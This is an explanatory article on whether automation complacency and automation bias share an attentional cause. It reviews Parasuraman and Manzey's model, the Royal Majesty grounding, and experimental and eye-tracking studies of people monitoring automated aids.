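# Do automation bias and automation complacency share one attentional mechanism?

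## What are automation complacency and automation bias?

Automation complacency and automation bias are two ways people go wrong when they work with automation that is usually right. Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Automation bias is letting the output of an automated aid replace one's own search for and weighing of information. A person may then overlook a problem because the aid did not report it, or act on advice that is wrong. Both ideas come from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and much of the early evidence concerns aviation.

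Researchers long treated automation complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both and argued that the two overlap and that attention plays a central part in each.

### Two kinds of work with automation

The separation exists partly because researchers studied different jobs. In supervisory control, a person mainly watches an automated process and steps in when the automation fails. A ship's officer does this on the bridge while the autopilot steers, as does an operator in a power plant's control room.

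A decision aid gives a person an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Examples are a fire warning in a cockpit and a mark on an X-ray where software has found something suspicious. Most research on complacency has used supervisory control, and most research on automation bias has used decision aids. The two settings overlap, since an alarm on a supervised system is also a decision aid.

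In either kind of work, the person can usually check whether the automation is right. Raw data are the gauges, images or records from which a person could judge the situation without the automation. For a radiologist they are the X-ray itself, and for a ship's officer they include the depth of the water and the view from the window. Verification means checking an aid's output against the raw data before acting on it. This works only if the raw data are independent of the aid, because a second screen that takes its figures from the same sensor will agree with the first even when both are wrong.

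### Complacency

In everyday speech, complacency is a smug attitude, but researchers need something they can measure. Parasuraman and Manzey drew three features from the definitions in use: a person is monitoring an automated system, they monitor it less than some standard requires, and performance suffers in a way an observer can detect.

Missing a failure does not prove that someone was complacent, because a person who checks a gauge as often as anyone reasonably could may still be looking elsewhere when it moves. Checking a system rarely can also be reasonable if it hardly ever fails, especially when other work is waiting. Before calling a person complacent, a researcher therefore has to state how often that person should have checked, which is called a normative sampling model. If the model sets the right rate at one look every 20 seconds and an operator looks once a minute, the researcher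 can measure that shortfall whether or not anything goes wrong.

Researchers are also especially interested in the first failure, meaning the first time the automation errs while a given person is using it. Until then, the person has learned only that the system works.

The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty shows what complacency can look like outside the laboratory. On June 10, 1995, the ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

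The ship's autopilot steered by positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver lost the satellites and switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading, without accounting for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed two small codes, "SOL" and "DR", to show that its satellite position was no longer valid. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to recognize the receiver's signal for invalid data, so the map at the console kept showing the ship on its planned track while the wind and sea pushed the ship west.

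The autopilot had an alarm that sounded when the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed measurements, so the positions agreed and the alarm did not sound.

The watch officers and the ship's master failed to notice the problem for about 34 hours. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plotting could not expose the error. A separate radio navigation system on the bridge, Loran-C, gave the correct position at the site of the grounding, and investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The second officer, who had the last watch, testified that he did not use it to check the GPS. Two other officers testified that they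 had compared the systems from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them.

All three features of complacency are present. The officers were supervising an automated system, the standard for checking it was the traditional practice of using at least two independent sources of position, and the ship ran onto a shoal. The NTSB listed the officers' "overreliance" as one probable cause, alongside poor training and deficient design. The other causes limit what the case can prove about complacency. For example, the installer never connected the receiver's output for a loud external alarm. With that alarm, an officer with ordinary checking habits might have caught the fault at once.

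This was also not a first failure in the strict sense. The officers had seen the GPS lose its signal before, generally for a few minutes at a time, and the position alarm had usually sounded. They lacked experience of a failure that made almost no noise. The investigators thought the crew had come to depend on the alarm instead of watching the receiver.

### Automation bias

On the last evening the officers not only neglected a gauge but also misread or failed to act on other signs that the ship was off course. The chief officer saw a radar target about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes and assumed it was that buoy without confirming it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. On the next watch, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights to the second officer. He never saw the next buoy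 on the route but told the master he had. He later testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". A few minutes after the master's last visit to the bridge, a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. By the lookouts' account, the second officer acknowledged each report and did nothing. The NTSB concluded that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display".

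To explain this part of the evening, the investigators turned from research on monitoring to research on decisions, including work by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. Mosier and Skitka used the term automation bias for relying on an automated aid's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. On this view, the aid serves as a mental shortcut. The shortcut usually works because the aid is usually right, but it leads to two kinds of error when the aid is wrong.

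An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the automation did not report it, as when a fire warning fails to sound and the pilot ignores an engine whose temperature is climbing on the gauge. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong, as when the warning sounds by mistake and the pilot shuts down an engine that every gauge shows to be healthy.

The best-known demonstration is an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described it as a test of 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives a full account of a study with the same design.

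The students did several tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took constant attention. They also watched a map, pressing a button each time their aircraft passed a marked point, and a set of gauges, pressing a button when a pointer entered a red zone. Half of them had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty advice, and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of the 100 events over eight trials, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

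Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that came without a prompt, or 41%. Students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same events, or about 3%. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy at 65%, but the mean she reports works out to 59%.) Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, a commission error rate of about 65%, although the correct readings were on the same screen. Only one student made no commission errors, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six wrong instructions.

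The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. Automation ordinarily brings a net benefit along with some errors, which makes the errors harder to call foolish. They count as errors in this experiment because the students knew which source to believe when the two disagreed.

The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. It announced 94% of events, and they guessed on average that it announced about 81%, so simple overconfidence in the machine does not explain the results well. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the tasks tended to make more errors of both kinds, although this correlation cannot show which came first. The students had minutes of practice and nothing at stake, but Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well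 as novices.

### Looking, taking in and weighing

The experimenters recorded which buttons the students pressed but not where they looked, so the 65% figure does not show what happened in the seconds before each commission error. Researchers describe the possibilities by separating two senses of attention.

Overt attention is where a person looks or which information they open. Experimenters can observe it with an eye tracker or by hiding each reading until the participant clicks on it. Covert attention is what a person mentally processes, which can differ from what they are looking at. For example, a driver thinking about a phone call can stare at a red light and still drive through it.

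The Royal Majesty's officers may have done something similar. Every hour they read coordinates off a GPS display about three inches high that also showed the two warning codes. All of them testified that they had not seen the codes, and their testimony indicated that they knew what the codes meant. This is called looking but not seeing, which means fixating on or opening information without taking in what it says. The NTSB suggested, as one possible reason, that the officers may have learned to pay the codes little attention because the codes had appeared many times during the earlier brief signal losses.

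A person can also discount information that contradicts the aid, which means noticing it but still giving the aid more weight. The second officer seems to have discounted the reports of the lights and the discoloured water, since he acknowledged them, though nobody can know how much thought he gave them.

Skitka's definition of a commission error covers both possibilities. People commit one when they follow an automated directive "at the expense of verifying it" against other information, or when they follow it despite contrary indications they have. She recognized these as competing explanations and designed further studies to separate them. Participants read short scenarios that gave automated and traditional instruments equal prominence and stated how reliable each was (99, 80 or 50%). Because participants already had this information, those who still preferred a less reliable computer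 could hardly be doing so because they had failed to look for it.

### Why a common cause would matter

If omission and commission errors both come from not looking at the raw data, getting people to look should reduce both. A designer could put the gauges next to the advice, and an employer could train staff to keep scanning them. If people instead see a reading that contradicts the advice and discount it, more looking will do little, and they will need help judging how much to trust each source. The two errors may also have different causes, in which case a remedy could reduce one without affecting the other.

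An early result from Skitka's group shows why this is a practical worry. In a second experiment, 144 students did the simulator task alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's directives, and others that they must. A third group was told to verify and also received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every directive. Working in pairs, seeing the prompt and simply being told to verify made no difference. The explanation reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under ordinary training, but had no effect on omission errors.

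A single cause could also produce this pattern, although the pattern seems to favour separate causes. When a wrong directive arrives, it can remind a trained person to check the gauge. When a directive is missing, the person gets no reminder and has to keep checking unprompted. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the students looked at, but Skitka's group counted only their errors.

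## What does the shared-attention model claim?

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model claims that complacency and automation bias both start when a person gives the raw data less attention because the automation usually handles the task. The model describes a causal chain without equations, so it predicts the direction of each effect but not its size. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* presents the model as a "heuristic framework" for further research.

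### From a tendency to an error

In a chemical plant, an automated aid might sound an alarm when something breaks and name the broken part. An operator can check both functions against the gauges. Falling pressure would reveal a leak that the alarm missed, and a normal flow reading would show that the aid was wrong to report a blocked valve.

The model begins with complacency potential, Parasuraman and Manzey's term for an operator's tendency to be less attentive when working with a particular aid. This depends partly on the aid, including how reliable it is and how much of the work it takes over, and partly on the operator's attitudes to technology and experience with the aid. An operator who likes machines and has seen the aid identify every fault correctly for a year will have a high complacency potential.

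The operator's workload and state, such as tiredness or motivation, determine whether a high potential becomes an attentional bias, in which the operator looks at the gauges less or takes in less from them. On a quiet shift, the operator may check the gauges anyway. When the phone is ringing and a delivery has just arrived, checking the gauges is the easiest task to drop because the aid is already monitoring them. Parasuraman and Manzey included this step because experiments had found complacency when manual tasks competed with the automated one for the operator's attention.

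The evidence on pressure is less consistent for decision aids. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automated advice in pathology, notes that some studies found people relied more on automation when short of time. Others, including a 2022 study that Manzey co-wrote, found they relied on it less. A deadline is not the same as a competing task, so these results do not refute the model, but they suggest that busier people do not always rely more on automation.

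In this model, attentional bias reduces the operator's situation awareness, which is their up-to-date grasp of what the plant is doing. This does no harm while the aid is right. When it fails, the same lapse can lead to either kind of error, depending on the type of failure. A silent alarm during a leak leads to an omission error, and a wrong diagnosis leads to a commission error.

Errors are therefore a poor measure of the bias, because an operator who has stopped looking at the gauges will make no errors until the aid fails.

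### Two feedback loops

The operator's experience then feeds back into complacency potential. Each time the operator skips a check and sees nothing go wrong, the saved effort makes them more likely to skip the next one. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. If the operator finds out that the aid has failed, trust drops and checking increases.

Reliable automation gives people many experiences of the aid working and very few of it failing. An aid that is right 99.9% of the time and gives advice ten times a day will fail about once in 100 days. A failure also has a corrective effect only if the person notices it. On the Royal Majesty, the system appeared to work each time the officers made their hourly plots.

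Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested both loops with 88 engineering students. The students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an aid that diagnosed its faults. For half of them, the first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

The results clearly showed the correction loop. One early failure by the aid caused a sharp drop in trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. In the groups that worked with the aid for longest, students who had seen it fail opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify its diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for students who had not. The students who had seen it fail kept checking at that level even as their trust recovered. When the aid gave its final wrong diagnosis, 2 of the 44 students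 who had seen an earlier failure followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. The difference is statistically significant, although it is based on only 11 errors.

The evidence for learned carelessness was much weaker. Students who saw only correct diagnoses trusted the aid more over time, but they did not check significantly less. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make them more likely to follow the wrong one. Among students with no earlier failure, 6 of 22 followed it after 5 correct diagnoses and 3 of 22 after 20. That difference could easily be chance, but it is the opposite of what the loop predicts.

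Manzey and colleagues concluded that both loops were at work. Their data support this for trust, but for behaviour they support only the correction after a failure. In a companion experiment, students did gradually drop checks that were useful but not strictly necessary, but still made about 93.5% of the necessary ones. The researchers thought this could be seen as a sensible way to save effort.

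A few hours in a laboratory may also be too short for carelessness to develop. Manzey and colleagues acknowledged that such effects usually build up over months and years. Researchers continue to use the idea. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) cites the 2010 review when explaining why operators over-rely on automation that has worked properly for a long time before its first failure.

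### Three ways to follow wrong advice

Parasuraman and Manzey distinguish three sources of commission errors. Suppose the aid in the chemical plant wrongly reports a blocked valve:

- The operator orders the repair without opening the flow reading, which is too little checking.
- The operator opens the flow reading while thinking about something else, does not register that it is normal, and orders the repair. This is inattentive checking, or looking but not seeing.
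- The operator sees that the flow is normal, realizes that this conflicts with the aid, and decides that the flow meter must be faulty. This is discounting.

Parasuraman and Manzey count too little checking and inattentive checking as attentional. They treat discounting as a bias in the decision itself.

The model depends heavily on inattentive checking, which allows an attentional explanation even for someone who opened every reading. Without separate evidence of what the person took in, researchers could use the term for any error that nothing else explains. To get that evidence, Manzey and colleagues stopped their simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis and asked what the readings had shown. A student who could report the contradiction but had still followed the aid must have discounted the contradiction. A student who had opened the reading but could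 not report it had probably not taken it in, though forgetting is hard to rule out.

Discounting can also cause omission errors. An operator may notice the pressure falling and reason that the alarm would have sounded if the drop mattered. So an omission error is not necessarily a failure of attention.

### What the model leaves out

Parasuraman and Manzey say that the model covers some kinds of automation bias but not discounting. They also exclude people who lack the knowledge to check the automation. If a patient who cannot read an X-ray accepts a wrong diagnosis from software, they do so because they have no way of judging it rather than because they withdrew attention from the X-ray.

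This exclusion matters more as automated advice reaches the general public. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) argues that researchers established the classical effects of automation only in trained operators working in bounded domains, so it leaves open whether those effects carry over to chatbots that answer anyone's questions on any topic. The claim about trained operators is too strong, since Skitka's student volunteers had just a few minutes of practice. But the students could read the gauges and knew that the gauges were always right, which is the kind of knowledge the model requires.

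### The argument from parallels

Complacency and automation bias behave alike, which is one reason to suspect a shared cause. Both occur in experts as well as novices, and both tend to grow as the automation becomes more reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

The parallels do not show that there is a shared cause, though they are a good reason to look for one. Long-sightedness and hearing loss, for example, both become more common with age, affect people in all occupations, and cannot be cured by practice. But long-sightedness comes largely from a stiffening lens and hearing loss largely from damage in the inner ear, so treating one does not treat the other.

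Experts make both errors, but this is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because experts are also prone to optical illusions, memory lapses and many other failings that have little to do with one another. This shows that knowledge is not enough to prevent either error, and many different mechanisms would explain that.

Resistance to training is a loose parallel between automation bias and complacency. In Skitka's second experiment, explaining the two errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, found the reverse with 24 participants in a process-control simulation. During training, some participants saw the aid miss faults, while others only heard that it might fail. Seeing the misses made participants less complacent about the alarm and reduced their omission errors, but it did not change how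 far they checked the aid's diagnoses or reduce their commission errors.

The result can be read as evidence for or against a shared mechanism. Omission and commission errors did not change together, which suggests that no single level of complacency governs both. But people made fewer errors on the functions they checked more, and their errors stayed the same where their checking did. That fits an attentional explanation in which people learn separately how closely to watch each function of the aid.

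Reliability could affect automation complacency and automation bias through two different processes, although the link with reliability is the most tempting parallel between them. As an alarm becomes more reliable, people have less reason to check the gauges unprompted, because they are less likely to find a problem the alarm missed. Reliable advice also deserves more weight when it conflicts with another source, even for a person who has looked carefully.

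A calculation shows how strong this second effect can be. Suppose that a fault has two equally likely causes, that an operator reading the gauges identifies the right one 95% of the time, and that the aid errs independently of the operator. If the aid is right 90% of the time and the two disagree, the probability that the aid is right is (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95), or about 32%, so the operator should trust the gauges. If the aid is right 99% of the time, the probability rises to about 84%, and the operator should trust the aid. Even with full attention, an operator who follows this rule will make a commission error whenever the 99% aid is wrong.

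A theory can also explain what influences complacency without covering automation bias. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation in which networks of simple linked units learn from experience. The simulation reproduces the basic complacency effect and how it changes with task complexity and with variation in the automation's reliability. The benchmark findings in the paper's abstract concern complacency, so reproducing them would not show that the same process makes people accept wrong advice.

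### A strong and a weak reading

On a strong reading, the shared-attention model claims that a single mechanism, withdrawing attention from the raw data, causes both complacency and automation bias. On a weaker reading, withdrawn attention causes complacency but only some automation bias, and the rest comes from how people weigh information they have taken in.

Parasuraman and Manzey's wording favours the weak reading. They call the phenomena "overlapping" and write that automation bias "also depends on" attentional processes "similar to" those in complacency, and similar processes need not be the same. They also exclude discounting, so they are not claiming that attention explains everything. However, they give attention a "central role", which makes the strong reading easy to adopt.

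In 2012, Manzey and colleagues wrote that their results supported the shared-attention model and that it covered "at least most kinds" of automation bias, a stronger claim than "some". They based this on their finding that nearly all of the commission errors in their second experiment followed incomplete or inattentive checking.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a paper on advice from large language models, credits the 2010 review with showing that both phenomena can be explained as problems of allocating attention, but doesn't mention the exception for discounting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". This definition centres on the one source of commission errors that Parasuraman and Manzey did not count as attentional. Combining it with the first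 paper's explanation would mean using attention to explain the part of automation bias that the model leaves out.

### Four predictions

The strong reading leads to four predictions that experiments can check. The weak reading allows exceptions to each of them.

If the shared-attention model is right, people who miss an unreported fault and people who follow wrong advice should both have checked the raw data less than a normative sampling model requires, and less than people who avoided the error. They should start checking too little while the automation is still working, because the model places the attentional bias before the failure. If people opened every reading and still erred, that would count against the prediction unless there were independent evidence that they were not taking the readings in.

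Under the shared-attention model, omission and commission errors should rise and fall together when a change in workload, reliability or training works by altering attention to the raw data as a whole. Changing only one function of the aid is a less decisive test, as the experiment by Bahner and colleagues shows. The best test would change something that affects the whole job, such as the number of competing tasks, and measure both errors in the same people.

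Under the shared-attention model, people who miss the most unreported faults should also follow the most wrong advice, at least when they are working with the same aid. Experiments that stage a single failure per person cannot test this, because each person can make only one error. A correlation would also need careful interpretation, since tired, unskilled or uninterested people might make more of both errors for reasons unrelated to the automation.

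Questionnaires offer another way to study differences between people. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) treats complacency potential as a general trait that a person has across situations, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey tied it to a particular system. Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new questionnaire items, partly because an older scale asked about specific machines, with statements such as "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller."

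Merritt and colleagues gave the new items to 475 people online and asked them how often they would monitor an automated system in different scenarios. Items about monitoring had a correlation of −0.42 with stated complacency, meaning that people who thought monitoring more important said they would do more of it. Items about using automation to lighten one's workload were not significantly related to stated complacency. This fits the view that complacency is about attention to monitoring, but both measures were self-reports, and people may behave differently on a busy shift. The scenarios also did not test whether the same people would accept wrong advice.

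Finally, restoring attention should remove both errors. If people look at the raw data and take it in, they should notice the unreported fault and reject the wrong advice. To test this, an experimenter would need to confirm that each person knew what the readings showed before deciding, not only that they had opened them. Any remaining errors would have to have a cause other than attention, most obviously the weight people gave to the aid.

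## Do people monitoring reliable automation look less at the raw data?

Eye-tracking experiments mostly find that people look less at the raw data when reliable automation is also monitoring it, and that people who miss a failure have often looked less than people who catch it. The evidence that looking less causes the misses is weaker, and some people look straight at the relevant display and still miss the problem.

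An eye tracker records where a person looks. Each pause of the eyes on one spot is called a fixation, and most last well under a second. Researchers divide the screen into areas, such as the gauges and the map, then count the fixations on each area or add up the time the eyes spent there (dwell time). They can use these measures to identify a person who has stopped checking, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

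### Air traffic controllers

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system that gives pilots more freedom to choose their routes. An automated aid warned the controllers of conflicts, in which two aircraft were going to come too close together. When the aid was reliable, it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than they were without it.

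Parasuraman and Manzey described the eye movements behind this result in their 2010 review. Controllers who missed a conflict that the aid had failed to flag had looked at the radar less than controllers did under manual control, while those who caught the conflict had not. The result fits the model closely because the radar is the raw data here, and the controllers who looked at it less were the ones who made the omission error.

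A later study from the same line of work, *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007), gave less clear results. Controllers handled a mixture of aircraft, some of which manoeuvred freely and were no longer their responsibility. They detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than they did manually. With imperfect automation, their performance fell significantly, but their eye movements to the freely manoeuvring aircraft did not differ. They may still have changed how they looked at the other aircraft, which this measure did not cover.

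Automation can also draw controllers' eyes away from the raw data by giving them something else to look at. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, tried to explain why aircraft over Sweden had come closer together in 2011 and 2012 than the rules allow, although the automated conflict detector was working as designed. Based on eye tracking of controllers in the field, they suggested a trade-off between examining the conflicts that the tool flagged and searching for others. A controller could therefore miss an unflagged conflict without being complacent, because checking the tool's alerts took up the time needed to search for it.

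### Where drone pilots looked

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) compared how missed failures and false alarms affect where people look. In the study, 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone to targets and answered questions about them, searched a camera image for small camouflaged objects, and watched gauges for system failures. Ten failures occurred over nine missions. Each lasted 30 seconds, after which the screen flashed red and an alarm alerted the pilot that they had missed it.

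One group had no automated help with the gauges. Another had a sound alert that announced every failure. The other two groups had alerts that were 60% reliable. One alert made three false alarms and missed one failure, and the other made one false alarm and missed three failures. The experimenters told pilots whether their alert was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect.

| Type of alert | Time looking at gauges (quiet periods) | Time looking at camera image (quiet periods) | Delay before looking at gauges (busy periods) | Failures detected (busy periods) |
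|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 50.0% | 19 s | 92% |
| Perfect | 5.7% | 58.7% | 4.5 s | 100% |
| Mostly false alarms | 11.3% | 56.4% | 16 s | 42% |
| Mostly missed failures | 18.6% | 45.5% | 4.0 s | 58% |

The delay starts at the alert, or at the failure itself for the group that had no alert. The percentages for the four display areas add up to more than 100 in every group, so they are better for comparing groups than for finding exact shares of time.

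Pilots with the perfect alert spent less than half as much time looking at the gauges as pilots with no alert, and more time looking at the camera image. The groups were small (seven or eight pilots each in the main analysis, judging by the reported statistics), but the difference in time on the gauges was large and statistically significant. This is good evidence that reliable automation makes people look less at the raw data.

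Pilots whose alert missed failures, by contrast, looked at the gauges more in the quiet periods than pilots with no alert, though the difference was borderline. All four groups detected every failure in those periods. In the busy periods, while pilots were inspecting a target, the group whose alert missed failures detected 58% of them, compared with 92% for the group with no alert. Looking more in quiet periods did not protect them when they were busy. Wickens and colleagues reported shares of looking time only for the quiet periods, so their table cannot show whether the pilots who missed a failure had looked less at the gauges when it occurred.

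The pilots who looked least at the raw data had an alert that never failed, so the experiment could not show whether looking so little would have made them miss a failure.

Pilots who experienced false alarms, by contrast, looked at the gauges about as much as pilots with no alert. When an alert sounded during a busy period, they took about 16 seconds to look at the gauges, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with the perfect alert. Wickens and colleagues explained the two patterns using Joachim Meyer's distinction between reliance, which means assuming that all is well while the alert is silent, and compliance, which means turning to the problem promptly when it sounds. Missed failures made pilots rely less, and false alarms made them comply less.

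Wickens and colleagues also calculated that pilots with false alarms spent about seven extra seconds studying the gauges to check that an alert was genuine. They got this figure by comparing delays in looking with delays in responding, but those delays are hard to reconcile. Pilots with no alert took an average of 19 seconds to look at the gauges in busy periods, but only 11.5 seconds to respond. Either some pilots noticed failures in their peripheral vision, or the two averages cover different sets of failures.

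### How much looking is enough?

The drone pilots with the perfect alert were not necessarily complacent, because they knew it was perfect and had other work to do. They spent 5.7% of their time looking at the gauges, which may have been more than enough.

A normative sampling model must account for the value of each look. Suppose a failure shows on a gauge for 30 seconds and an operator glances at it at regular intervals. Glancing every 30 seconds catches every failure, and glancing once a minute catches half of them. Now suppose there is one failure a day and an alert announces 99% of them. An operator who glances once a minute will miss one failure about every 200 days. If the time saved prevents a worse mistake elsewhere, glancing less often is the better choice.

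This example also shows a weakness of dwell time as a measure. Someone who looks at the gauges 5.7% of the time looks at them for about 3.4 seconds a minute. If they take one long look, the gauges go unwatched for almost 57 seconds, and they could miss a 30-second failure entirely. If they take seven evenly spaced half-second glances, the longest gap is about eight seconds. In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman describe a measure that separates the two cases, neglect latency, which is the time between one fixation on an area and the next.

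Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk at NASA, outlined a model that predicts where people will look. Its name, SEEV, stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value:

P(looking at an area) = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much an area stands out, and effort is how much work it takes to move the eyes there. Expectancy is how likely the person thinks something is to happen there, and value is the importance of the task the area serves. Reliable automation plausibly lowers expectancy, since someone who trusts the alerts does not expect to find a failure without one. Expectancy and value are good reasons to look somewhere, while salience and effort mostly are not. Researchers could therefore use a version of the model with only expectancy and value as a standard and measure how far people fall short of it.

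Wickens and his colleagues applied modelling of this kind to a simulated robot arm. Participants moved the arm towards a target by hand, with a guidance line on the screen, or by supervising an autopilot that followed the line. The automation worked for six trials. On the seventh, it had the wrong coordinates and guided the arm into a table, and a warning about nearby hazards also failed. Performance with the autopilot was the best when it was right and the worst when it was wrong, while the guidance line gave some of the benefit with little of the harm. Wickens said people look less at a process when automation does more of the work, and that his group's model accurately predicted how much worse they would respond to the failure.

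Airline pilots also change where they look when automation takes over. *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (2017) reports eye tracking of 17 Boeing 737 crews in a full-motion simulator. With the autopilot on, the pilots spent significantly less time looking at the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is climbing, diving or banking. This need not be complacency, because pilots need that instrument constantly only when they are steering by hand. It is more worrying that the pilot assigned to monitor the flying pilot tended to look at the same things as the flying pilot instead of covering what the flying pilot was not looking at, so both were likely to miss the same information.

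### Near-perfect automation

Most laboratory automation fails far more often than real automation does. To get closer to real conditions, Pak, Foroughi and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, asked 73 people to monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, one missed target and one false alarm.

Only 34% of participants caught the target that the automation missed, while 67% caught its false alarm, perhaps because only the false alarm prompted them to check. Participants who detected the failures dwelled longer on the centre feed and moved their eyes to it significantly more often. Those who caught the false alarm also had more complex eye movements around the time it occurred.

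All of the participants were monitoring near-perfect automation, so comparing them can't show whether automation made them look less at the raw data. But even with the same automation, they differed in how they looked at the data, and these differences were associated with who caught the failures.

### Does looking less cause the misses?

In the experiment by Pak and colleagues, the comparison between people who detected a failure and people who missed it is correlational. Looking at the feeds more may have helped people find the failures, or people who were better at the task may have both looked more and recognized failures more readily.

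Some of the extra looking may be a result of detecting the failure rather than a cause of it. Pak and colleagues measured the complexity of eye movements over two minutes centred on the false alarm, so half of that period came after the error. A participant who noticed something odd would naturally look around to check it.

Accident records have a similar problem. Mumaw and Billman describe a Commercial Aviation Safety Team analysis of 18 airline accidents and serious incidents. In all 18, the crew's attention had moved away from the flight path before they lost track of what the aircraft was doing. But the analysis covers only flights that went wrong, and crews on uneventful flights also look away to do paperwork. Measuring how much looking away raises the risk would require comparing the two kinds of flight.

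A stronger test would change how people look and then see whether they catch more failures. The closest study to this is Bagheri and Jamieson's *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour* (2004). They told participants how the automation's reliability depended on the situation. With constantly and highly reliable automation, the condition in which people usually do worst, these participants detected significantly more failures than participants in earlier experiments who had not been told this. Bagheri and Jamieson thought the participants had understood the automation better and so divided their attention more efficiently.

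This gives the model some support, because it suggests that better attention leads to fewer misses. However, the comparison was with earlier experiments, so other differences between the groups could have contributed. The information may also have helped in ways unrelated to where participants looked, since someone who knows when the automation is likely to fail may be quicker to believe a strange reading. An experiment could separate these effects by prompting some participants to look at the gauges at random moments, without telling them anything about the automation, and counting the failures they missed.

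### Do trust ratings predict where people look?

Asking people how much they trust a system is much easier than tracking their eyes, but their answers only partly predict where they look. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, combined three experiments and separated three kinds of trust: performance-based (how well the automation does its job), process-based (how it works) and purpose-based (what its designers intended it for). People with higher performance-based trust looked at the automated monitoring task less often. The other two kinds had no such relationship with looking.

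People who believe that automation rarely fails have a direct reason not to check it. A person can understand how an alarm works and believe that its makers meant well, but still think that it breaks down every week. A questionnaire that combines understanding, trust in the makers and perceived reliability into one score will therefore track gaze less well than one that measures only perceived reliability.

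The direction of the relationship also depends on which display the researchers count. *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025) studied 34 participants who switched between automated and manual driving. Those who trusted the automation more looked at the displays inside the car sooner, more often and for longer, especially at areas on a tablet. A driver's most important raw data are outside the windscreen, so looking more at a screen may mean looking less at the road.

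Trust also changes in response to what people see. In the experiment by Pak and colleagues, participants' trust rose when they did not detect the automation's failures and fell when they did. This matches the feedback loops in the shared-attention model. Because trust can change in this way, we can't tell from a correlation between trust and looking which came first. Trust and looking also don't always change together. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students kept checking the aid thoroughly after their trust in it had recovered.

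### Looking in the right place and still missing it

People monitoring automation usually have manual tasks too, as participants did in the original complacency experiment of 1993, and the displays for these tasks are separate from the automated one. The simplest explanation for a missed failure is that the person was looking at a manual task. In 1997, Duley and colleagues tested this by superimposing the automated display on a manual one, so that people could see both without looking away from either. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, the participants were still complacent.

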